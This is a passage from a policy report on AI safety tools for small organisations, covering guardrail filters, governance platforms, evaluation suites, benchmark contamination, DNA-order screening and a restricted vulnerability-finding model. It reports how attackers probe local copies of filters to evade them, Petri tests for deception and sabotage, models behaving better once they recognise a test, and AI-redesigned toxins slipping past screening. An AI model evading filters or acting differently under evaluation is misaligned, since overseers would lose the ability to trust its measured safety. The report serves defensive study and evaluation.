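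The smallest filters can fail developers who lack the hardware to run larger ones. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million parameters, for computers with few resources. In BELLS-O it caught 0.2% of the harmful requests in less widely used languages. This low score is not a design fault, because Meta built the model to recognise the wording of common jailbreaks rather than harmful requests in general. But a developer in Durban who picks it because it runs on her laptop would have almost no protection against a harmful request in Zulu. A hosted open model would protect her better for a few dollars, if she has a reliable connection and a bank card that the host accepts.

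### When attackers have a copy

Attackers who have their own copy of a filter can privately test disguised requests on it as often as they like. With a hosted filter, they have to send each attempt to the vendor, who may notice and block them.

How much difference this makes is uncertain. BELLS-O deliberately leaves out attacks that adapt to a particular filter. Kang and colleagues used such attacks and concluded that most guardrails remain vulnerable to them. Their paper covers both open and closed filters, but neither it nor BELLS-O measures how much longer a closed filter withstands a determined attacker.

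Keeping a system closed gave no obvious protection against the fixed disguises in BELLS-O. Of the 19 systems tested, 17, including every closed one, caught fewer than half of the harmful requests that used one type of disguise. The other two, both free detectors, caught more but also flagged most of the harmless requests in the same disguise.

Filters that look for familiar wording are especially easy to get around, even for someone who has never seen the code. In Meta's own test, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of English-language jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 1%. In BELLS-O, it caught 93.1% of one collection of real jailbreaks from the internet, but only about half across all four jailbreak collections.

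An operator can make an attacker's copy of a filter less useful by retraining the filter on its own examples, changing the cut-off or adding a second filter that the attacker doesn't know about. Chennabasappa and colleagues expect outsiders to contribute new rules and detectors to LlamaFirewall, as they have long done for open-source tools that detect network intrusions. However, Meta kept its jailbreak test private so developers cannot tune a filter to it.

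These defences require staff, so published filters probably expose small organisations to more risk than large ones. But small organisations may also face less determined attackers. A school's homework chatbot mostly faces curious pupils, and a free filter that catches 95% of plainly worded harmful requests is much better than no filter. A bank whose agents can move money has more reason to keep some of its defences secret, but it can still use an open filter for the rest.

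## Governance platforms: compliance software sold by quote and its free alternatives

Governance platforms keep records of an organisation's AI systems and the rules that apply to them. A small company can use one for free or pay more than $40,000 a year.

### One CV-screening tool, from inventory to audit

Suppose a 30-person software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. Some of these employers want proof that the tool is fair before they buy it.

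The company first creates an inventory entry that gives the tool's purpose, its version, the data behind it and the employee responsible for it. The entry also names any model the company rents from a supplier, because a change to that model could change the rankings. Some platforms can search a company's computers for AI that nobody has listed.

Next, someone rates the risk by answering questions about what the tool does and whom it affects, and the platform matches the answers to the law. The European Union's AI Act treats software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications as "high-risk" (Euronews, 2025). The platform then lists the duties that come with the rating. These include writing technical documentation and running a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

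The company then needs evidence that it has met each duty. Suppose it runs 1,000 old CVs through the tool, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 120 of the women (24%). An employee uploads the result and links it to the duty to check for bias, and a manager signs it off. The platform records who uploaded and approved the result and when, and can flag that a new test is due when the tool is updated.

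An auditor can now start from any duty in the law and find the evidence for it without asking staff to search their email. This auditor would probably work for a customer or a certification firm, because the AI Act lets the maker of a CV tool assess its own compliance before selling the tool.

The platform cannot check whether the company interpreted its test sensibly. American regulators' rule of thumb for hiring is that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. The women's rate here is exactly four-fifths of the men's, so the tool passes. But if the men and women were equally qualified and the tool treated them alike, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time. So the company could have complete records for a tool that disadvantages women.

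### What a year costs

In October 2026, IBM's *watsonx.governance purchasing options* listed a basic risk and compliance plan from $3,500 a month, or $42,000 a year, for one module that one person can use at a time. A version sold through Amazon's cloud also starts at $42,000 but covers five AI use cases and 25 simultaneous users, so it is better value for a company with several systems.

IBM sells its tools for documenting, evaluating and monitoring models separately, at pay-as-you-go prices starting from $0.64. The small company could therefore probably afford IBM's help with testing its CV tool, but not with relating the results to the law.

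Other vendors charge far less. Validaitor listed a starter plan at €490 per AI system per year in June 2026. Templates for the AI Act and for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, cost another €1,000 a year plus €100 per system. Modulos announced a free plan in March 2025, saying that small firms faced "financial and staffing barriers" (*Democratizing AI Governance*, 2025). The plan gave each organisation one user, one project and the full set of legal frameworks, with support from the user community.

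| Plan | One AI system, per year | Five AI systems, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Modulos, free plan as announced | €0 | Not covered |
| Validaitor Starter, with legal templates | €1,590 | €3,950 |
| Validaitor Team, with legal templates | €2,440 | €6,200 |
| IBM Risk & Compliance Basic | $42,000 | At least $42,000 |
| IBM Risk & Compliance Advanced | $77,400 | At least $77,400 |

IBM's prices exclude taxes. Validaitor charges extra for testing, from €490 a year per million tokens. If each CV takes about 1,000 tokens, one million tokens would cover the 1,000 CVs in the example.

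Both companies negotiate some prices. Validaitor gives individual quotes for its Enterprise plan, which is meant for groups with subsidiaries. IBM charges by the number of processor cores for the version that customers install themselves, but doesn't list a rate.

Still, a company with one AI system can find a platform for €1,590 or less. Its own staff will probably cost more. If an employee who costs €60,000 a year spends one day a week on the inventory, tests and documents, that time costs €12,000, more than seven times Validaitor's price. The free plan from Modulos would save the company only the €1,590. Modulos could withdraw the plan, as Google is doing with Perspective, so the company should keep its own copies of the records.

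### What the free tools leave to the user

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives away a testing framework that helps companies check how they develop and manage AI, and a software toolkit for testing the models. Its Project Moonshot evaluates large language models. By November 2026 the foundation had combined Moonshot with its Starter Kit, a guide to testing the safety of applications built on such models.

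For the CV tool, AI Verify could supply questions to answer and tests to run. The company would still have to install the software, prepare suitable CVs and interpret the results. It would also have to track its legal duties separately, although a spreadsheet is enough for one system. The foundation also runs a programme that brings companies together with specialist testing firms, and another that accredits testers, so it seems to expect that many companies will want help.

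On 4 August 2026 Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that sells support for open-source software, announced a more ambitious project called asago, short for AI Safety and Governance Orchestration. According to IT-Online, the software will read an organisation's written policies, match them to recognised lists of AI risks, generate tests for those risks and recommend safeguards. It will then write the settings that apply them. If the CV company's policy forbids discrimination against women, an auditor should be able to trace that clause to the test that checks it and the safeguard that enforces it.

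Nobody can yet judge whether asago works, because it has not been released. Gadget's *ASAGO turns AI rules into safeguards* describes the project as still in its formation phase, with a release planned under the Apache 2.0 licence. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Alan Turing Institute are among those involved. The first small companies to benefit will probably be those with experienced engineers, because asago is meant to produce settings for Kubernetes, Terraform and Ansible, which engineers use to manage large numbers of servers. Red Hat may hope that users of the free software will pay it for support.

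There is better evidence that people use open-source tools with a narrower purpose, such as AI Fairness 360, which IBM created and the Linux Foundation now hosts. It measures whether a model treats groups of people differently. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools such as this one but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. The practitioners mostly lacked a common procedure, which is one of the things that vendors of governance platforms sell.

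### What auditors still lack

Ojewale and colleagues looked for gaps in the supply of audit tools. They catalogued 390 tools, including guides and checklists as well as software, and sorted them by the audit stage they support. They also interviewed 35 people who build or use such tools, from 24 organisations. The interviewees came largely from the researchers' professional networks, and most worked in North America. The catalogue covers mainly English-language tools and stops in September 2023, so it is of little use for assessing the newest platforms.

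Free and open-source tools made up 77.9% of the catalogue. The share across the whole market is probably lower, because the catalogue could include only publicly listed tools. About half the entries were tools for setting and managing standards, and only 8% of those included any code or data. The rest were documents, such as statements of principle. A company can therefore get plenty of free advice on what to check, but its own staff have to turn that advice into tests.

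Free software for the tests themselves was also fairly common. Just under a third of the tools in the catalogue measured or explained how a model behaves. About 30% of these were proprietary, compared with 22% of the whole catalogue. Among tools that explain a model's decisions, 42% were proprietary. Several interviewees doubted that popular measurement methods were valid and wanted the code and data published so others could check them.

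The largest gaps were at the beginning and end of an audit. About 45 tools helped people discover harms, about 13 helped them campaign for changes afterwards, and only two helped auditors present their findings. The CV company could easily find software to compare men with women once it had thought of doing so, but it would find much less help in discovering that the tool also gives lower scores to applicants who took time off to care for a relative.

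Interviewees said that free tools still take a lot of work. A government auditor said that the team had to find and combine open-source tools, which takes expertise. Another interviewee complained that web scrapers break constantly and suggested putting expiry dates on audit tools. Others asked for long-term maintenance funding, the same need that Heartbleed exposed at OpenSSL.

### Faulty methods in official tools

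A small company has reason to be cautious about a free governance tool, even one that a government recommends. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, reviewed 18 governance tools used by governments and international organisations. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* reports that 38% of them, or about seven, contained "faulty fixes". These were methods for measuring or improving fairness and explainability that did not work well, or that researchers had shown to be unsuitable outside their original use. Some of the methods came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems that governments want to measure.

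The tools were also often poorly documented, according to IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*. Dixon is concerned that an organisation that measures its system badly will also correct it badly.

This can happen with SHAP, a popular open-source method that explains a model's decisions by estimating how much each piece of information contributed to a result. For a rejected job applicant, it might show that a two-year gap in employment lowered the applicant's score most. The company might then tell the applicant that filling the gap would have secured an interview, but SHAP doesn't establish that. Ojewale and colleagues cite research arguing that such estimates are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for telling people how to change a decision. They also note that official guidance often suggests tools of this kind.

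The review is three years old, and governments may have corrected some of the tools since. It also doesn't show that paid platforms use better methods. Outsiders could find these faults because the guidance was public, and would have more trouble finding the same faults in a product that only customers can open.

### Why small companies do less

Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) collected answers from 351 people, nearly all at organisations that operate in the United States. It found that companies with 500 employees or fewer do less to govern their AI than larger companies do.

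| Practice | Small (up to 500 staff) | Medium (501 to 5,000) | Large (over 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a policy on using AI | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Has a governance role or office | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| Trains staff on AI every year | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| Has a plan for AI incidents | 36% | 62% | 51% |
| Has a process for following new rules | 51% | 70% | 72% |

Among small companies in the survey, 54% said that pressure to bring products to market quickly held governance back, and 40% cited a lack of budget or other resources. Medium-sized companies cited a lack of resources almost as often, at 39%, yet they were far more likely to have policies and governance staff. Lack of money therefore explains only part of the difference, and some of the missing money was presumably needed for staff rather than software.

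These figures call for some caution because Pacific AI, a governance vendor, sponsored the survey and helped recruit respondents through its newsletter. The published results also give inconsistent figures for the share of small companies that monitor their AI systems in use (9% and 29%), though both are well below the 48% for all companies.

In Ireland, organisation size made little difference. Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026), a survey of 250 senior leaders carried out with Microsoft, found that 45% of smaller organisations and 49% of large ones had formal AI policies. About 51% of the smaller organisations had at most one kind of oversight, such as testing before release or human review of important decisions, compared with 61% of the large ones. Only about 50 large organisations took part, so that ten-point gap could easily be chance, but the results don't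 suggest that large Irish organisations are ahead.

The British figures are closer to the American ones. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found that formal written policies on AI were most common among large businesses, at 56%. Overall, 17% of businesses that use AI had no policy on it.

Nather's security poverty line covers more than money, and the same seems to be true of AI governance. A free platform would help small companies that lack a budget, but it would not give them someone to run it or a reason to delay a launch. A legal deadline might give them a reason to delay.

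### The AI Act's timetable and its help for small firms

Days before that deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The duties for high-risk uses such as CV screening were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

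Some companies have even longer to comply. A CV tool on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its maker later changes the design significantly. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the maker must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that keeps improving its tool will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. Data protection and discrimination laws already apply to these tools.

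The European Union has also made compliance simpler for small firms. The European Commission must produce a short form for the technical documentation, and certification bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized companies can simplify parts of their quality management system if they are not tied to a larger group. The original Act gave that option only to the very smallest companies. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, on its own or with other countries. In a sandbox, companies can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

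Small companies also face lower limits on fines. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for a small company is whichever is lower. If the CV company has a turnover of €2 million, the most it could pay is €60,000. IBM's basic plan would cost more than half that every year, so fear of a fine is a poor reason to buy it. The CV company has more to lose if employers stop buying its tool.

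Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that most of this help now extends to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. They get the simpler documentation and the lower fines.

The help reduces paperwork more than it reduces the work behind it. A small company that uses the short form must still cover every subject in the full documentation, and the European Union requires the same level of protection from companies of every size. The CV company, for example, still has to test its tool for bias, whichever form it uses.

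### Is a paid platform worth it?

Vendors can argue that they keep up with the law so that their customers don't have to. The change of timetable supports this argument, since a free checklist written in 2025 would now give the wrong date for the high-risk duties. Only about half the small companies in the Gradient Flow survey had any process for following new rules. But the regulation is public, and law firms such as Orrick publish free summaries. A company with one AI system could probably keep up by reading a few of these a year. The service is worth more to a company that sells many products in several countries.

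Support is a better reason to pay. An interviewee of Ojewale and colleagues, who worked at a large technology company, said that many organisations don't know where to start and that a tool with a built-in framework helps. Another described a communication gap between compliance staff and engineers. A vendor that explains the law to the CV company's engineers and helps them choose tests could save them weeks. Buyers should check that this support is included, because a subscription may cover only the software.

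The argument that customers can hold a vendor responsible is weaker. Under the AI Act, the company that sells the CV tool is responsible for it, whatever software the company used to prepare the documents. A vendor could promise to pay if its customer failed an audit, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell similar guarantees, but neither IBM's nor Validaitor's price list includes such a promise.

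Paying for components that go into the product does bring a legal advantage. Suppose the CV tool relies on a ranking component from another company. The European Union requires that supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will provide so that the CV company can comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components have no such duty, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The CV company could inspect an open component itself if it had someone with the skills to do so.

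Critics object that completed forms don't make an AI system safe, whether the forms are sold or free. Researchers call it "audit washing" when an organisation uses an audit to make a harmful practice look acceptable. In the Irish survey, 39% of organisations that ban staff from using public AI tools for work told Trinity College Dublin that staff use them anyway. A platform would accurately record that such an organisation had a policy, even though its staff were breaking it.

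The records are still useful. Without an inventory, a company may not know which systems to test, and without dated results it can't tell whether a new version is worse than the last one. But the benefit depends on how good the tests are and whether anyone acts on the results. A paid platform has no obvious advantage on either point, since it can use the same flawed measures as a free one, and its customer decides what to do about a bad result.

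For a company with one CV tool, a free plan or a spreadsheet can hold the records. The company would do more good by spending the savings on an independent tester to look for harms it hasn't thought of. The tester should be free to report bad news. One civil-society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies mostly let in people who will praise the technology. A good tester would also question the difference between 30% and 24% before the company recorded it as a pass.

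## Test sets and DNA screening: free software with secret contents

Safety tests with secret questions can run on public software, because knowing how a test works does not reveal the answers. Companies that make DNA to order can also use public software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a list of harmful sequences that the software misses would help anyone planning an attack. ROOST's image matching also combines public code with restricted lists of fingerprints.

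A small organisation may therefore get the software for nothing and still depend on whoever keeps the contents.

### Inspect and Petri

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released its testing framework, Inspect, as open source. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, gives an example whose dataset contains short stories about people moving things around a house, with a question about each story and the correct answer. In one story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the question is where she will look for it. The solver puts the question to the model, tells it to reason step by step and has it criticise its own answer. The scorer uses another model to judge whether the final answer means "pantry", however it is worded. A hospital could replace the dataset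 with questions and answers about drug doses and keep the same solver and scorer.

Some expert testers have replaced their own software with Inspect. Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models, switched after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, another evaluator, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect, and other governments also use Inspect. Ecosyste.ms counted 1.9 million downloads in a month, although many probably came from automated systems that reinstall the software for every run.

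More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, but a few do most of the work. The 15 most active accounts on Ecosyste.ms's list had proposed 1,316 changes, and Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, and one other developer proposed 1,000 of those. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. The package listing for a September 2026 release, UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), still names the institute as the author.

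Inspect is of little use without tests to run on it. A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200, but it has had the usual trouble with upkeep. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which ran the collection for AISI, asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. That left it with at most two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer bug reports promptly. Staff at AISI and its American counterpart had complained about tests that crashed or failed without anyone noticing, so users were repeating each other's checks. Arcadia Impact appealed for $50,000 and got it from individual grant-makers. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder ought to provide hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

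A London nonprofit, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection. It accepts code only from contributors it has approved and asks everyone else to report faults. Anyone may still copy and change the tests, so this restriction saves the maintainers time without limiting who can use their work.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour that is hard to capture in a list of questions. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the other people in it. The auditor might pose as a manager who asks an AI bookkeeper to hide a loss. The model under test responds, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript of their conversation for deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic tried the first version's 111 starting instructions on 14 models. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more scenarios.

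Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. An AI company that publishes a test for its competitors' models as well as its own has a conflict of interest. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral.

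Petri's scenarios are public, but a developer gains less by training on them than on a fixed exam, because the auditor improvises the rest of the conversation and users can write their own instructions. Publishing the scenarios could still make tests easier for a model to recognise if they end up in its training data, and a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The latest version has an add-on that runs the test with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use.

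### How training on the questions raises a score

Developers gather so much text from the internet that they can train models on test questions by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from a programming-contest site but none of ten recent ones.

Suppose a safety test has 12,000 prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, and a chatbot would answer 480 of them (4%) unsafely. If its training data included 6,000 of the prompts with safe answers, and it memorised them all, it would give only 240 unsafe answers, all to the other 6,000 prompts, and its measured rate would fall to 2%. People who write their own dangerous prompts would still get an unsafe answer 4% of the time.

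The leak could change a buyer's decision. AILuminate, a safety test from the nonprofit MLCommons, grades each chatbot by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with a reference system's. If the reference system's rate is 2%, the chatbot in this example deserves a grade of "Fair", but the leak would raise its grade to "Good". If 9,000 of the prompts had leaked, its grade would be "Very Good".

Real models do not memorise so perfectly. In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six public tests, mostly of mathematics and science. The clean model scored 42.5% on average and the contaminated one 53.3%, a gain equivalent to learning the answers to about a fifth of the questions it would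 otherwise have got wrong. The effect varied widely, from no change on one mathematics contest to a near doubling on another, from 21.7% to 40%. On two of the six tests, the contaminated model beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples, almost ninety times as much data.

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to models' initial training data. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models benefited more. Adding more fresh data reduced the effect. A famous test that hundreds of websites have copied is therefore probably at greater risk than an obscure one, and the risk increases with model size.

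### AILuminate's withheld prompts

MLCommons publishes enough of AILuminate to show what the test is like, but not enough to train on. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, with 1,000 practice prompts and 1,000 official prompts for each (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. Its *Technical Users* describes four ways to take the test.

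| Version | Prompts | Access to the prompts | What grades the answers | Results publishable under MLCommons' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | On request | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

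The software that runs the test is open source, so a small developer can try the demo without asking anybody, but the grades may be less reliable. Llama Guard 4 missed almost 30% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, and a weak evaluator will pass some answers that it should fail. Ghosh and colleagues tuned MLCommons' private evaluator to let as few unsafe answers through as possible, so it instead marks many safe answers as unsafe.

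MLCommons keeps that evaluator secret because a developer could otherwise install it as an output filter. The chatbot would then block every answer that the evaluator marks as unsafe and get a perfect score, while still giving unsafe answers that the evaluator wrongly marks as safe.

Even confidential prompts stop being useful when models improve enough that nearly all of them pass, or when the prompts leak. MLCommons holds prompts in reserve, and MLCommons (2026) describes a plan to retire official prompts when they no longer distinguish safer systems from less safe ones. It cites BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of AI tests, which gave 26 tests a median of 5 out of 100 for longevity and gave AILuminate 75. AILuminate scored high partly because its developers had worked through an early questionnaire on such failures before the release. Still, the median suggests that most public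 safety tests go out of date quickly.

Truong and colleagues argue for this combination of secret questions and public design. They compare it with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose owner keeps the questions secret but publishes what the exam measures and how well it predicts university grades. Economic theory gives some support. In one model they discuss, a worker who isn't told which measures of performance will count spreads effort across all of them. This holds when the worker is risk-averse and knows more than the employer about which tasks are easiest to do well. A developer facing a hidden safety test is in much the same position, and the easiest way to prepare may be to make the model safer.

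### Hiding the questions from the company under test

Testing a model on its owner's servers partly exposes a hidden test, because the tester has to send every prompt there. The owner can promise not to keep the prompts, but a mistake could still put them into the next model's training data. Testers can avoid this with an open-weight model by running it themselves, but owners of closed models rarely hand over the weights.

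In August 2026 Google and four partners announced a test in which neither side saw the other's secrets. It used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The chip first produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, which both sides compare with the fingerprint they expect. Google then sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted prompts. Each side reviews the code that will handle its material, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The tester gets the results, and the enclave shuts down.

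AVERI, an American institute that evaluates AI, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using AILuminate prompts from MLCommons's reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The nonprofit OpenMined makes the open-source software that coordinated the exchange of prompts and answers. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

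The pilot did not fully end the compromise in which one side always had to expose something, although Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present it that way in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chipmaker do not work together against them, and here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services verified the signed fingerprint, and that AVERI could not inspect some of the code that ran Gemini. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The method already protects well against accidental leaks, but a tester who distrusts Google would want another company's cloud and code that outsiders can read.

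The method is not ready for small testers either. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took far more effort than the hardware. The largest models would also need many connected enclaves instead of one. Their report explains how the tests ran but does not give the model's scores, so the public did not learn how safe Gemini was.

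Researchers also restrict test data because it could do harm. Waibl and colleagues restrict access to the BELLS-O datasets for this reason, though anyone may use their code. This is also why few collections of genuinely harmful answers exist. The hazard is a much stronger reason for secrecy in biology.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how these companies look for dangerous orders. Software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, checking both the DNA and the protein it would produce. The company reviews any close match. It also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

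Companies can get screening software free or buy it. IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, publishes the code of its Common Mechanism, so anyone can examine how it screens orders. Companies run it on their own computers, which keeps customers' orders in-house. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, also offers free screening but keeps its database on its own servers. A company's software scrambles each order before sending it, so SecureDNA does not learn what the customer wants and the company cannot read the list of dangerous sequences. Commercial vendors such as RTX BBN sell screening software and maintain the database for their customers.

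The Common Mechanism is the easiest of these to inspect and the hardest to take away from its users, but an attacker can also run a private copy, as with a downloaded guardrail model. SecureDNA keeps its list from attackers, but companies must rely on a free hosted service, as Perspective's users did. Paying a vendor makes the most sense for a company that wants someone to call when a match is hard to interpret.

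False matches are common because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with ordinary ones. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a widely used free program for comparing sequences. On average, 34% of BLAST's results wrongly indicated a similarity to something dangerous. A small DNA company that uses free software still has to pay someone who can tell false matches from real ones.

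### When AI redesigned the proteins

This kind of screening catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles something on the list. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the biochemist David Baker used AI to produce altered versions of a known toxin. They submitted the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council, told them they probably should not distribute their paper.

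Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that thousands of redesigned variants had got past screening (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). *Red-teaming as an imperative* adds that in every case some variants got past at least one screening tool. The researchers worked with screening providers on a fix before they published, and the updated tools flagged 97% of the variants.

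At that rate, about 30 of every 1,000 such sequences would still pass. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, says the 97% applies to the most dangerous sequences and the designs were computer predictions. Some of the proteins might not have worked, so the figures measure how well the software recognises a design, not how many usable weapons it would stop. The company's customer check is a separate barrier.

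A follow-up by the same group, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences, which are harder to detect. Two of the four reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, which exceeds the standard in the American government's screening framework. The other two improved after further upgrades. The researchers concluded that the tools worked but developers urgently need methods that do not depend on resemblance.

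Anyone can read the results of the *Science* study, but Wittmann and colleagues placed the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, which sorts them into tiers by how much harm they could do. To access the restricted tiers, researchers have to apply, explain who they are and what they intend to do, and agree not to pass the material on.

This arrangement seems sensible because screening providers had the update before attackers could read about the flaw, and outside scientists can still repeat the work if they have a good reason. It mainly disadvantages people without a well-known employer. A researcher at a small university may struggle to prove she is trustworthy, and a new DNA company that has written its own screening program cannot test it on the redesigned sequences until IBBIS approves. IBBIS could help such companies by running the test for them and telling them only what share of the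 sequences their software caught.

### What outsiders can check

Keeping the contents secret also hides any mistakes in them. Nobody outside MLCommons can go through AILuminate's official prompts as Kaye and Dixon went through governments' published guidance. A developer who gets a poor grade on self-harm, for example, cannot read the prompts that produced it.

Secret tests also raise some concern about favouritism. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation that writes a secret test and also deals with the companies that take it may shape the test to suit them. AILuminate's developers included employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and sponsoring companies could choose to have their systems included in the first results. As a precaution, MLCommons bought the prompts from outside suppliers under non-disclosure terms and did not share them widely within the working group.

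Readers can use the public sample to check the quality of the official set. If 5% of all the prompts were badly written, about 60 of the 1,200 in the demo should be too. A reader who counted them could estimate the share in the original official set to within about 1.3 percentage points, provided that MLCommons really drew the sets at random. The estimate becomes less reliable as MLCommons replaces official prompts, unless it refreshes the public sample at the same time.

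Outsiders can test the whole DNA screening system by placing orders. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a May 2024 study in which Edison, Toner and Esvelt approached 38 suppliers with disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 were willing to fill them. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening. The consortium called the study misleading. It said that the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer.

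The objection is fair for the customer check, since a supplier has good reason to trust a famous laboratory. For the same reason, the study cannot show how the suppliers would have treated an unknown customer. A regulator could find out by sending test orders from unknown customers, after the suppliers had agreed to be tested but without telling them when. It could then publish each supplier's result without revealing what it had ordered, so that a small laboratory could choose a supplier using test results instead of relying on claims about its screening.

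## Project Glasswing: a vulnerability-finding model for chosen partners

The researchers who found a vulnerability in DNA screening gave the screening companies a fix before publishing anything. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave defenders access first. It released Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software.

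### Why the same model helps both sides

To repair a flaw, a defender has to find it and show that it is real, often by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs the same two things, and Mythos Preview can supply both with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

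Defenders have more left to do at that point than attackers. Somebody must write a fix, and everyone who runs the software must install it. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. A clinic that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks.

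Anthropic therefore decided against a general release. It named twelve launch partners, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised these users up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. According to Fortune (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic had privately warned American officials that the model made large cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

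### What the model found

Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software by 22 May. Anthropic did not say how many candidate flaws the partners had checked. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model.

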